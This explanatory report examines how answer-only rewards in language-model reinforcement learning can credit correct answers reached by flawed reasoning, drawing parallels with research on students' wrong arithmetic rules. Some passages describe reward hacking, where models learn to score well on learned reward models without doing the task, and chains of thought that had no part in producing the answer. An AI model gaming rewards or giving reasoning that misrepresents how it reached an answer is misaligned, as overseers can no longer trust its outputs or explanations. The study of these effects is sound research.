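# Answer-only rewards and right-for-the-wrong-reasons behaviour in AI systems

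## What answer-only rewards are and how a right answer can have wrong reasons

An answer-only reward is a training signal for an AI model that depends only on whether the model's final answer is correct. Developers use such rewards to train language models on mathematics, programming and other work where a program can check the result. But a correct answer can come from faulty reasoning, a problem familiar from schools. A student working out (-8) - (-5) writes that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that there are negatives, so the answer is -3. That answer is right, but the same rule also gives -3 for (-5) - (-8), where the right answer is 3.

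The example comes from Imran and Bulathwela (2026). *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* studied answers from the mathematics platform Eedi and states the rule behind this one as subtraction with negatives making the result negative. This is a flawed procedure because it gives the right answer only for some numbers. A sound procedure, which works for any numbers, treats taking away -5 as adding 5.

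For a student with this rule, (-8) - (-5) is a coincidence item, a question on which a known flawed procedure gives the correct answer. (-5) - (-8) is a discriminating item, because the sound and flawed procedures give different answers. Which label applies depends on both the question and the flaw. A student who adds the two sizes and puts a minus in front gets -13 on (-8) - (-5), so for that student the same question is a discriminating item. A teacher who sets only coincidence items and marks only answers will give full marks to both the student who understands and the student who doesn't.

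### How the training works

Language models are first pretrained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The resulting base model can already solve some maths problems. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model using rewards for its responses. In one established form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which response they would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, for a simpler method in which a program checks the answer and gives a fixed reward if it is correct and nothing if it isn't.

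Most RLVR systems, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). One round of it goes like this:

1. The model writes several separate attempts at the same question. Each has a chain of thought, which is the text before the final answer, and then the answer.
2. The program compares each answer with the known correct one and assigns a reward, say 1 or 0.
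3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. The result is the attempt's advantage: (reward - average) / standard deviation.
4. Training changes the model's internal numbers so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. A cap on the size of each change, and usually a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, keep the process stable.

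The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that each attempt is always compared with other attempts at the same question. A correct answer gets a large advantage when most attempts fail and a small one when most succeed. If every attempt gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the question has no effect.

Suppose a model makes sixteen attempts at each of the two subtractions. Nine use the sound procedure, three use the "make it negative" rule, and four go wrong in some other way.

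| Attempts | (-8) - (-5), correct answer -3 | (-5) - (-8), correct answer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 by the sound procedure | reward 1, advantage +0.58 | reward 1, advantage +0.88 |
| 3 by the "make it negative" rule | reward 1, advantage +0.58 | reward 0, advantage -1.13 |
| 4 with other errors | reward 0, advantage -1.73 | reward 0, advantage -1.13 |

On the coincidence item, where the flawed rule happens to give the right answer, training reinforces each flawed attempt as strongly as each sound one. On the discriminating item, where the rule gives a wrong answer, attempts that use it are penalised. Every word in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a false step in a lucky solution gets as much credit as the true steps around it.

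*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero on about 5.3 million attempts, sampling 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps. A second reward of equal weight checked that the model put its reasoning between the right tags, but nothing graded the reasoning itself. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

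### Why developers check answers, and what they miss

The method is popular partly because of results like that and partly because it is cheap. The survey *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) points out that someone has to verify only the final answer, so annotation costs little and the method scales easily. It adds that a final answer can usually be judged by a clear standard, while judgements about intermediate steps are open to dispute. DeepSeek also kept learned reward models out of R1-Zero's training because, in its experience, models in large-scale reinforcement learning learn to score well with them without doing the task. The company suspected, too, that human demonstrations would limit the model to human ways of solving problems. By October 2026, rewarding only a correct final answer was a standard way to train reasoning models, according to *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026).

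The alternative to an answer-only reward is a process reward, which also scores the steps leading to the answer. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls answer-only rewards, also known as outcome rewards, cheap and scalable where a checker exists. It warns that process rewards need expensive labels and can reward steps that only look plausible. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that "outcome" refers to where the reward is applied, not to who or what assigns it. A learned judge that grades only final answers therefore also gives an answer-only reward.

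The answer check does not assess how the model reached its answer. DeepSeek's own researchers, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), acknowledge in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model can reach the correct answer "through flawed logic or fortunate errors", and that models trained on final answers still frequently produce invalid proofs. They responded by training a second model to grade whole proofs as rigorous, roughly sound or fundamentally flawed, and used the grade as the reward.

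*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists only one failure mode for RLVR, solutions that pass verification without being correct. This leaves out cases like the subtraction student, where the checker correctly accepts the answer -3 even though the reasoning behind it is wrong.

### Three failures that share a vocabulary

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, describe a language model solving a puzzle about four coins. The coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit and has the wrong weight, and the task is to find it in as few weighings as possible. The model begins by weighing the 1 and 2 gram coins against the 3 and 5 gram coins. Those sides would not balance even if every coin were genuine, so the deductions that follow are unfounded. The model still answers "2", which is correct. In a physics example from *ContextRL* (2026), a model misreads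 a picture of two magnets repelling each other as showing them attracting, but still picks the right option.

A flawed-but-correct answer is a correct final answer reached by an unsound procedure. Answer-only rewards raise this problem even when everything else works as intended.

A faulty checker causes a different problem. For example, a program that tests code on three inputs may accept code that fails on a fourth. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) formally defines "leaks" as incorrect responses that the checker accepts. A better checker would stop leaks but would not help with the coins or the subtraction. Researchers blur the two problems, partly because "false positive" and "reward hacking" can each refer to either one. Ye and colleagues use "outcome reward hacking" for flawed reasoning behind correct answers, while others reserve "reward hacking" for wrong results that the checker accepts.

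A written explanation may also have played no part in producing the answer, as when a student copies -3 from a neighbour and then writes out a perfect derivation. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested models for this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* by cutting the chain of thought short at successive points and making the model answer immediately. If the model already gives its final answer near the beginning, the remaining text did little to produce it. They trained a small model with RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle, and on 19 of them the measured influence of the chain of thought on the answer fell. This test does not measure whether the reasoning is valid, since a model can reach its answer through invalid reasoning or write a valid explanation that had no effect on it. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) uses the term "spurious reasoning" for both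 invalid derivations and explanations that played no part in producing the answer.

Leaks and idle explanations still matter to the evidence on correct answers reached by flawed reasoning. Experiments with a faulty checker can show what a model learns from rewards it did not earn. Explanations that play no part in producing the answer limit how much a reader can learn from them about the model's procedure.

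### The dispute

Researchers disagree about what answer-only training does to flawed reasoning. Ye and colleagues hold that it strengthens flawed reasoning, because each lucky success produces an update in favour of the path that led to it. The reward can therefore rise while the reasoning gets no better. In a sample of 2,000 responses from a small mathematics model, they found flawed reasoning in about 26% of the correct ones, as judged by another language model. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, accept that base models often reach correct answers by coincidence, but argue that training still favours sound reasoning. Sound reasoning succeeds more often, they argue, so over many attempts it receives positive advantages and flawed reasoning receives negative ones. This argument does not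 hold on a coincidence item, where the flawed rule succeeds every time. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, regard flawed-but-correct answers as useful stepping stones early in training, when a model can do no better, and as an obstacle later. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that the reasoning behind correct answers improved substantially on problems the model could learn, but stayed poor on many of the others.

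### What "entrench" can mean

Critics worry that answer-only rewards entrench flawed procedures. The word covers three separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Training *amplifies* a flawed procedure if the model uses it more often afterwards. To show this, a researcher has to count how often the procedure appears on the same questions before and after training, and say whether the rate is a share of correct answers or of all attempts, because that choice can change the conclusion. Ding and colleagues trained a model whose accuracy rose steadily while its rate of flawed-but-correct answers stayed at around 30%. Read as a share of correct answers, which is how they report the rate for models before this training, the figure suggests no amplification. But if accuracy doubled from 40% to 80%, for example, flawed-but-correct answers would rise from 12% to 24% of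 all attempts, and sound solutions would double as well.

Training *preserves* a flawed procedure if it leaves the procedure in place. If the model keeps showing the procedure at the same rate, that is some evidence of preservation. A falling rate doesn't rule it out, because a model may stop showing a procedure that it could still use. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that RLVR changed the distribution of a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. Discriminating items are the natural test for preservation, especially those unlike the training questions.

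Training *hardens* a flawed procedure if it makes the procedure more difficult to correct later. To test for this, researchers can take two models with similar error rates, one that earned rewards with the flawed procedure and one that did not, give both the same corrective training, and compare how much each needs. Counting errors at the end of the original training is not enough, because how often a model uses a procedure does not show how hard the procedure is to remove.

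### How far the comparison with students goes

The comparison is safe when it concerns only questions and marks, because two procedures earn the same mark on a coincidence item, whoever or whatever follows them. Extending it to learning is riskier. That assumes that credit for an answer makes a learner more inclined to use the procedure that produced it, and that this happens in roughly the same way in a child and a language model.

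The student with the subtraction rule may believe that this is how negative numbers work, and can defend that belief or give it up when shown a counterexample. A model is better described by tendencies than by beliefs. In the invented case above, it used the sound procedure nine times and the flawed rule three times on a single question. A bad step in one attempt may also be a slip with no rule behind it. Ding and colleagues' definition counts any correct answer with at least one logically invalid step, so it includes both slips and stable rules.

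R1-Zero made far more attempts than a student does, but the gap is smaller per question. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, analysed records from a mathematics tutoring program in which students averaged between 25 and 91 recorded first attempts per topic, depending on the topic. R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts, about 26 per question, in 1.6 passes through its question set. But all of these attempts adjusted one model, so what it learned on one question could carry over to any other. The long run could support either side of the dispute, because it gives the model more chances both to meet a question that separates sound reasoning from faulty reasoning and to earn credit by coincidence.

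Imran and Bulathwela suggest asking students follow-up questions that probe understanding, as a practical way to catch a misconception behind a correct answer. A teacher can ask one on the spot, but answer-only training has no such step. A question that would expose the misconception comes up only if someone has put it in the training set.

Students and models also have different starting points. Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*, an account of research on 1.3 million student interactions with educational software, attributes differences in students' achievement largely to earlier opportunities to practise. A base model has already read a vast amount of worked mathematics, good and bad, before its first reward. *What Outcome RL Buys* cites an earlier finding that base models outscored the versions trained on outcomes on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts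 is right, when hundreds of attempts were allowed. If that holds generally, answer-only training mostly changes how often a model uses methods it already has, whereas a child meeting negative numbers for the first time may be making up the rule on the spot.

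## Interviews and error catalogues of students who are right by wrong rules

*Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes a twelve-year-old who did well in mathematics while following rules that fail on simple questions. Erlwanger was visiting a sixth-grade class to help students who had fallen behind, but the teacher considered Benny, as he called the boy, one of her best mathematics students. Benny was also in the small group that had completed the most units of the course. Even so, he told Erlwanger that 2/10, written as a decimal, is 1.2.

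The course was Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI), which Benny had followed since second grade. Students worked alone through a fixed sequence of small objectives and moved on when they scored at least 80% on a test. A teacher's aide checked their answers against a key that gave one answer per question, then handed the work back, so the teacher learned of a difficulty only if the student raised it. Nobody had to ask Benny how he got his answers.

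### Benny's rules

Benny's rules were consistent and he could explain them. To turn a fraction into a decimal, he added the top and bottom numbers and put a decimal point in the sum. For 5/10 he got 15 and wrote 1.5. The same rule gave 1.5 for both 4/11 and 11/4. When Erlwanger asked whether turning the fraction upside down mattered, Benny said it didn't.

To add decimals, he added the digits as whole numbers and gave the answer as many decimal places as the two numbers had in total, so .3 + .4 became .07. Counting decimal places this way is correct for multiplication, where he got .7 × .5 = .35. Anyone who saw only his multiplication would have thought he understood decimals.

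He had several rules for adding fractions, and told Erlwanger that "in fractions we have 100 different kinds of rules." If the bottom numbers were the same, he correctly added only the top ones, so 3/10 + 4/10 became 7/10. In other cases he added the tops together and the bottoms together, so 2/1 + 1/2 became 3/3, or 1, instead of 2 1/2.

Benny passed his tests partly because his rules gave correct answers to many exercises. Erlwanger found that Benny added fractions and multiplied decimals correctly in most exercises. When he scored below 80%, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and quickly changed his own to fit. The worksheets made this easier because a group of exercises often began with a model answer and continued with similar exercises.

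He knew that 1/2 and 2/4 are the same number, and he rightly objected that the aide marked 2/4 wrong when the key had 1/2. But he concluded that his other rejected answers were also correct, only in the wrong form. He had worked out 2 + .8 as 1.0 and 2 + 8/10 as 2 8/10, and he thought these were the same answer "no matter what the key says". He said that finding the version in the key was like "a wild goose chase".

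Benny could discount a bad mark, so he kept his wrong rules even after questions that should have exposed them. Reinforcement learning leaves less room for this, because a model can't dispute a low reward. Benny is therefore a poor guide to what answer-only rewards do on questions where a wrong rule gives a wrong answer, but a better guide to questions where a wrong rule happens to give the right answer, because he had no bad mark to discount there.

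Erlwanger blamed the course, especially a testing programme that "rewards correct answers only regardless of how they were obtained". He tried to correct Benny's mistaken rules himself, in two 45-minute visits a week over eight weeks. Five weeks later Benny correctly wrote 29/10 as 2.9, but he still gave .07 for .3 + .4. Measuring things had at least made him doubt that rule. He knew that his height and a friend's, 157.5 cm and 145.5 cm, added up to 303 cm, while his rule gave 30.30.

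### What one student can show

Benny's case shows that a student can make good progress through a course of mastery tests with rules like these, but a single interview study can't show how many students are like him. It also can't show that IPI caused his trouble, because Erlwanger didn't compare him with a similar child on another course. Erlwanger acknowledged that many factors probably contributed and called for research on students of other backgrounds and abilities.

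Leatham and Winiecke (2014), in *The case of the Case of Benny*, found 311 citations of the 1973 study of Benny in 253 publications. A quarter of the citations used it to support the claim that correct answers do not imply understanding. They concluded that the study deserved its influence, although it has no methods section and some later writers got its details wrong or stretched its claims. They consider it trustworthy because the interviews are detailed and many researchers have continued to rely on it. That continued reliance is weak evidence, since specialists can share a mistaken belief. Leatham and Winiecke add that later research further supported the study, and the catalogues of students' errors are part of that research.

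### Subtraction bugs

In the 1970s John Seely Brown and Richard Burton began looking for wrong rules in the test papers of large numbers of children. They used the programming term "bug" for a small, consistent fault in an otherwise correct procedure. A child with a bug may still answer most problems correctly, just as a program with a bug may run correctly on most inputs.

Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977) explained the method in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*. They broke subtraction into its component skills, such as finding the difference between two digits or borrowing from the next column, and wrote each as a small program. They also wrote faulty versions. The computer could swap in a faulty version, work through a test and produce the answers that a student with that bug would give. If these matched a real student's answers, the bug was a good candidate for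 explaining them.

In one example, a student called Max worked out 437 - 284 as 253 instead of 153. His teacher told him that he had forgotten to take 1 from the 4 after borrowing, which meant nothing to Max because he hadn't borrowed. In each column he had subtracted the smaller digit from the larger: 7 - 4 = 3, 8 - 3 = 5 and 4 - 2 = 2. The same rule gives the right answer to 437 - 214, which is 223, because each top digit is larger than the one below it.

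Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, published a long list of bugs they had found in children's work. One is to borrow from the leftmost digit instead of the next digit along. On 733 - 216, a student with this bug takes the borrowed ten from the 7 and gets 427 instead of 517. Brown and VanLehn suggest that a student could develop this bug by practising borrowing only on two-column problems, such as 73 - 26. There the leftmost digit *is* the next digit along, so every practice question is a coincidence item, on which the wrong rule gives the right answer.

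Another bug on the list concerns zeros. When the student has to borrow from a 0, he or she changes it to 9 but does not go on to take 1 from the digit to its left. Here is how the three bugs do on three questions:

| Procedure | 437 - 214 | 437 - 284 | 733 - 216 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct subtraction | 223 | 153 | 517 |
| Smaller digit from larger | 223 | 253 (wrong) | 523 (wrong) |
| Borrow from the leftmost digit | 223 | 153 | 427 (wrong) |
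| Change 0 to 9 and stop | 223 | 153 | 517 |

A student with the last bug gets full marks. To find it, the teacher needs a question like 306 - 187, where the bug gives 219 instead of 119.

Asking to see the working wouldn't always help either. On 437 - 214, every step Max writes is true. On 73 - 26, a student who borrows from the leftmost digit crosses out the same 7 and writes the same 6 as a student who understands borrowing. Their work would differ only on other questions. Proposals to grade a model's steps as well as its answer face the same limitation, because a grader can mark down only faults that appear in the text.

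Schoenfeld (1982), in *Recent Advances in Mathematics Education*, summarised Brown and Burton's 1978 findings from a 15-question subtraction test given to 1,325 students. More than 20% of the answer sheets matched one of Brown and Burton's bugs exactly, and about another 20% matched one closely. The test also identified 107 students who could not borrow from zero and scored 60% because they missed all six questions that required it. These students had one specific gap, although their score alone would suggest they were unreliable at subtraction in general.

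### How far to trust a diagnosis

Brown and VanLehn required a bug to reproduce a student's answers to an entire test. Even so, matching answers shows only that a student behaves *as if* following a certain rule. Brown and colleagues pointed out that two different bugs can produce identical answers to every question. Young and O'Shea (1981) offered a simpler account of the errors that Brown and Burton had analysed, in which students left out steps of subtraction or applied rules from other arithmetic tasks. Their model accounted for about two-thirds of the errors in over 1,500 problems done by ten-year-olds, excluding mistakes in basic number facts.

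Many children's errors don't fit the catalogues. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) notes that programs for diagnosing subtraction errors had failed to diagnose about half of the children they analysed. Some of these children may follow rules that nobody has listed. Others may change rules from one question to the next, or make slips.

Problems on which different rules give the same answer can also mislead people who are trying to diagnose a bug. Brown and colleagues turned their catalogue into a computer game, BUGGY, in which trainee teachers set problems for a simulated student and tried to work out its bug. One trainee decided that the student added two numbers by writing the bottom one after the top one. He tested this on sums such as 23 + 6, where it gives 236, and each answer fit. The actual bug was to write a single-digit number after the other number, whether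 it was on the top or the bottom. The two rules differ only when the single digit is on top. For 8 + 12, the trainee predicted 812, but the bug gives 128.

After about an hour and a half of practice with BUGGY, 24 trainee teachers fully explained 75 of 168 sets of patterned errors, up from 55.

### Counting false corrects

The catalogues were built mainly from wrong answers. In *Psychometric Approach to Error Analysis on Response Patterns of Achievement Tests*, Tatsuoka, Birenbaum and colleagues (1980) studied the right answers that wrong rules produce, which they called "false corrects". They used a test of 64 additions and subtractions with positive and negative numbers, taken by 127 eighth-graders after three weeks of teaching.

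One girl always added the absolute values of the two numbers and took the sign of the number with the larger absolute value. Her rule gives -10 for -6 + 4, where the right answer is -2, but it gives the right answer, -19, for -14 + -5. Tatsuoka and colleagues calculated that if answers reached by wrong rules earned no credit, as many as 27 of a student's 64 answers would change from right to wrong. In that extreme case, wrong rules produced 42% of the marks available on an ordinary classroom test.

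Students kept to their rules on the 64-question test, where they got no feedback. But on a computerised test with short review lessons between rounds, quite a few switched rules, some from the right rule to a wrong one. So a rule a student follows may not be a settled belief.

### Longer decimals and larger decimals

Two wrong rules about decimals can fail on opposite questions. Steinle and Stacey (2002) asked 3,204 students in Grades 4 to 10 to choose the larger of two decimals, such as 0.8 and 0.75. A student who believes that longer decimals are larger chooses 0.75, perhaps because 75 is more than 8, but correctly chooses 0.75 over 0.6. A student who believes that shorter decimals are larger gets the first pair right and the second wrong.

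Each of these students scores one out of two, so their total marks would not distinguish them. Steinle and Stacey therefore classified students by which of 30 carefully chosen pairs they got wrong. *Travelling the Road to Expertise* (Stacey, 2005), a later overview of the research, describes a system of 11 codes for response patterns.

The rules were common. According to the University of Melbourne's *Prevalence and Persistence of Misconceptions*, which gives figures from the same project, 74% of Year 4 students answered as if longer decimals were larger, compared with 5% in Year 10. The share who believed that shorter decimals are larger rose from 9% in Year 4 to 19% in Year 6, then fell to 8% by Year 10. These figures imply that a Year 4 teacher who set only pairs in which the longer decimal was larger would have given about three-quarters of the students full marks for using a wrong rule.

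Even a good score on a well-chosen set of questions leaves some doubt. The University of Melbourne's *Summary of Misconceptions about Decimal Numbers* calls students who can generally pick the larger decimal "apparent experts". Steinle (2004), in *Changes with Age in Students' Misconceptions of Decimal Numbers*, reports that some students seemed to use a partial method, such as rounding to two places, and to fall back on an old misconception when it failed. Rounding fails on 0.75 and 0.7512, for instance, because both become 0.75. A student who then falls back on "longer is larger" will still correctly choose 0.7512, so the question reveals the partial method only in students who fall back on "shorter is larger".

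### Asking for a reason

All these methods need questions where the wrong rule gives a wrong answer. Researchers can also find wrong rules by asking students for their reasons. In a two-tier test, students answer each question and then choose or write a reason for their answer. Researchers can then count the students who gave the right answer for a wrong reason, even on a coincidence item. But students may pick a reason because it sounds good, and a written reason may be too short to judge.

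Imran and Bulathwela used data of this kind from Eedi, the mathematics platform behind the example of (-8) - (-5). The dataset has 20,964 responses to 15 multiple-choice questions, and students wrote a short explanation with each answer. Expert raters had sorted the responses into three groups. About 60% had the right answer and sound reasoning, and 38% had a wrong answer that showed a misconception. The remaining 343, or 1.6%, had the right answer and flawed reasoning.

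How far a right answer can be trusted depends on the share of right answers that were flawed. Sixty per cent of 20,964 is about 12,580, and adding the 343 flawed ones gives about 12,920 right answers, so just over 2.6% were flawed. The share was nearly the same in the data the researchers held back for testing, at 61 of 2,282.

The cases were spread unevenly across the 15 questions, so the average is less reassuring than it sounds. Two questions accounted for 245 of the 343 cases, or 71%. The question (-8) - (-5) had 138, and finding the missing number in A/10 = 9/15 had 107. The next question on the list, 1/2 ÷ 6, had only 19.

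Imran and Bulathwela explain the concentration by the numbers in the two questions. With the numbers in the subtraction question, the "make it negative" rule gives the correct answer. In the fractions question, some students notice that 9 - 3 = 6 and others cross-multiply without understanding proportions, and both get the correct answer, 6. By contrast, hardly any students solved 2y = 24 correctly with flawed reasoning. For example, a student who reads 2y as a two-digit number beginning with 2 will answer 4 instead of 12.

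On the fractions question, a student who cross-multiplies mechanically has a sound procedure, even if the student can't say why it works. It works whatever the numbers are, so checking final answers would give no reason to discourage it. If the raters counted such students among the 107, some of these cases show a lack of understanding rather than a rule that would fail on other questions.

### Is it the question or the kind of question?

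Imran and Bulathwela concluded that the problem lay in two particular questions and not in procedural questions as a class, which students can answer by following a memorised rule. They classed six questions as procedural, eight as conceptual and one as mixed. The odds of a flawed-but-correct response were 5.6 times as high on the procedural questions. Without the two worst questions, both of them procedural, the ratio fell to 1.0, which means no difference.

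This test is weaker than it looks. The researchers removed the two questions because they had the most cases, and almost any group looks better without its two worst members. They acknowledge that with only 15 questions, they can't fully separate the effect of a question from the effect of its type. The arithmetic supports their conclusion better. The rule "make it negative" gives the right answer to (-8) - (-5), which is enough to predict that students who use that rule will get the question right.

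### Can an AI grader find these cases?

Imran and Bulathwela also tested whether language models could detect the flawed reasoning from the students' explanations. T5, a small model trained on other responses from the dataset, detected it in 57% of the 61 test cases. Google's Gemini 3 Flash detected it in 84% without special training. Two open Llama models did about as well as Gemini on these cases, but they correctly identified only 68% and 55% of the sound explanations, compared with Gemini's 94%. With only 61 cases, the detection rates are rough estimates, and Gemini's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 91%.

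T5 was almost perfect at recognising wrong answers, so its difficulty was with the reasoning. In an exploratory analysis of which words influenced the models most, the student's answer carried more weight than the explanation in the cases the models missed, and less in the cases they caught. This suggests that the models had learned to take a right answer as a sign of right reasoning.

Because correct answers with flawed reasoning are rare, even a good grader raises many false alarms. Imran and Bulathwela estimate that Gemini would raise about 4.3 for each real case. A teacher could lower this ratio by first using the answer key to set wrong answers aside. Of 1,000 responses, about 600 have correct answers and sound reasoning, and 16 have correct answers but flawed reasoning. Gemini would find about 13 of the 16, and if it wrongly flagged 6% of the 600, it would raise 36 false alarms. The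 teacher would still question almost three students needlessly for each real case found.

The test most relevant to AI training used solutions written by language models. The researchers gave Gemini 200 solutions to competition problems that had correct final answers but contained reasoning errors marked by people, and 200 matched solutions with wrong answers. Gemini detected 93.5% of the errors when the answer was wrong and 83% when it was right. So a developer who uses a model like this to grade reasoning should expect it to do modestly worse on flawed solutions with correct answers, which an answer check also misses.

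### What short explanations leave open

In a follow-up paper, *The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) report that the students' explanations averaged 16 words. Explanations this short often can't show whether a student has a misconception or just didn't write much. Imran and Bulathwela therefore gave the graders another option, "needs clarification", and a description of the expected method.

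With this option, Gemini caught 71% of the flawed-but-correct answers and asked for clarification on another 18%. A smaller open model, Gemma 4, caught 84% and asked about another 11%, but it also flagged 18% of the sound answers as misconceptions, or about eight false alarms for every real case. Without the description of the expected method, Gemma caught as many real cases but wrongly flagged 25% of the sound answers.

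In most of the real cases that Gemma sent for clarification, the human raters had labelled the reasoning flawed but could not name a misconception. This suggests that some of the 343 cases are explanations that were irrelevant or too vague to earn credit, rather than wrong rules. The count could also be too low, because a student with a wrong rule may write so little that the rule doesn't show.

For seven of the cases, the researchers had a model write follow-up questions, including some that the suspected rule would get wrong, but they have not yet tried these on students. Their results come from one platform and only 15 questions, so the 2.6% can't be generalised to mathematics as a whole. The figure would rise or fall with the share of questions like (-8) - (-5) in the test.

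### Checking questions in advance

Imran and Bulathwela cite the maths teacher Craig Barton's design rule that students should not be able to answer a diagnostic question correctly while they hold the misconception it is meant to detect. Before setting a question, the question writer tries each known wrong rule on it and changes the numbers if any of them gives the right answer.

However, changing the numbers can hide a different mistake. Suppose a teacher replaces (-8) - (-5) with (-5) - (-8). The new question exposes the "make it negative" rule, but a student who ignores the signs and subtracts the smaller number from the larger gets the right answer, 3. On the original question, that student would have answered 3 instead of -3. The teacher should use both questions, because neither exposes both mistakes.

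Tatsuoka and colleagues took this approach in their computerised test. After each answer, the program listed the rules that could have produced it and chose the next question to eliminate some of them. For adding positive and negative numbers, they found that at most four questions were enough to identify a student's rule, as long as the rule was on the list and the student used it consistently. Subtraction was much harder, because there were nearly 300 possible wrong rules.

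The method's main limitation is that it depends on a list of wrong rules. Tatsuoka and colleagues found that students taught with a number line made different mistakes from those taught with verbal rules and stories, so a list made in one classroom may not work in another. To screen a model's training questions this way, a developer would need a list of the wrong rules that language models use, and schoolchildren's bugs could only be a starting point.

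## Classroom experiments on practice and grading

Choosing questions that expose wrong rules matters more if earning marks with a wrong rule makes a student keep it. Researchers have rarely tested directly whether it does, because they would have to strengthen children's misconceptions on purpose. Crooks and Alibali (2013), in *Noticing relevant problem features*, gave this reason for studying undergraduates instead. Most experiments either drill people in a valid but narrow method or give some children more varied practice problems than others.

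### Water jars

The psychologist Abraham Luchins published the best-known experiments in 1942. He gave people three unmarked jars and asked them to measure out an exact amount of water. In one problem, jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target is 100. Using the method B - A - 2C, the solver fills B, pours from it to fill A, which leaves 106, and then fills C twice, which leaves 100.

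Shulman's *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1951) describes the usual sequence of problems. The first six needed the long method. The next two, called "critical" problems, could be solved by either the long method or a much shorter one. For example, with jars of 23, 49 and 3, a solver can get 20 from either 49 - 23 - 3 - 3 or 23 - 3. The ninth problem was to get 25 from jars of 28, 76 and 3. The long method gives 42, so the solver has to use 28 - 3. Two more critical problems followed. For someone who applies the long method out of habit, the critical problems are coincidence items and the ninth is a discriminating item.

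In one group of college freshmen, 77% of solutions to the first two critical problems used the long method. People who had not practised it almost always found the short method. But Shulman pointed out that a practised solver can finish the long method in seconds and that looking for a shortcut might take longer, so using the long method on the critical problems may be sensible.

The ninth problem is a better test because solvers who stick to the habit fail it. Under ordinary conditions, 58% of the schoolchildren in one comparison failed. When Luchins told a class that the test was timed and would affect their grades, 95 of 98 children failed. The experimenters also taunted these children for being slow, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of grades.

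Luchins believed that practice beyond the first problem made no difference. Crooks and McNeil (2009) tested this in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* by randomly assigning 81 undergraduates to solve between 0 and 40 practice problems that required the long method.

| Number of practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
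| Used the short method on both critical problems before the discriminating item | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the discriminating item | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Used the short method on both critical problems afterwards | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

One practice problem was enough to make most people miss the shortcut, but they recovered easily. After 40 practice problems, most people could not solve the problem that required the shortcut. These results contradict what Luchins claimed about the amount of practice.

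The bottom row bears on whether practice makes a habit harder to correct. After everyone was given the same discriminating item, the share using the short method rose from 0% to 60% in the group with 10 practice problems, but only from 7% to 29% in the group with 40. The groups were small, averaging about 13 people. The people with 40 problems may also have been tired or bored, although they solved the last one faster than the first.

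The long method was correct on every practice problem, so these experiments show the effect of practising a method that is narrow rather than false. The solvers became less flexible just from repeating a method that worked, without getting any marks as they went along.

### The equals sign

Arithmetic lessons may produce a similar habit. Many American children read the equals sign as an instruction to work out the answer. This reading gives the right answer on ordinary sums such as 3 + 4 = __, but on 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __, a child who follows it adds all the numbers and writes 15 instead of 9. A child may do hundreds of ordinary sums before meeting an equation that exposes the misreading.

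Nicole McNeil and Martha Alibali studied the misreading in *Why Won't You Change Your Mind?* (2005). They argued that children learn from ordinary sums to expect the calculation on the left and the answer on the right, to read the equals sign as "the total", and to perform every operation on every number. As Crooks and Alibali recount, children who held these habits more firmly did worse on equations like 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __ and were less likely to learn from a lesson in solving them.

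This looks like hardening, but the children were not randomly assigned to their habits. A child who finds mathematics difficult for some other reason might both keep the habits and learn little from the lesson.

McNeil and Alibali did use random assignment with undergraduates. After a short set of tasks designed to bring the three habits back to mind, only 42% of one group solved at least seven of eight equations, compared with 92% of a control group. In a later experiment by McNeil and colleagues, which Crooks and Alibali also describe, undergraduates who had just practised ordinary additions such as 8 + 4 did worse on these equations and on simple algebra than students who had done another task. Many added all the numbers, as young children do. So practice on coincidence items can make a wrong procedure more common, at least for a short time and in people who already know the correct one.

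Crooks and Alibali studied how this happens. They had 115 undergraduates either match sums, words such as "total" and pairs of numbers, or do similar tasks with letter strings and neutral words. All the students then wrote down equations from memory after seeing them briefly, and solved some equations. Those who had worked with sums remembered the equations less accurately and made more mistakes solving them. Their memory errors statistically accounted for the effect on solving. A student who remembers 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __ as 3 + 4 + 5 + 3 = __ will answer 15 without making any error in arithmetic.

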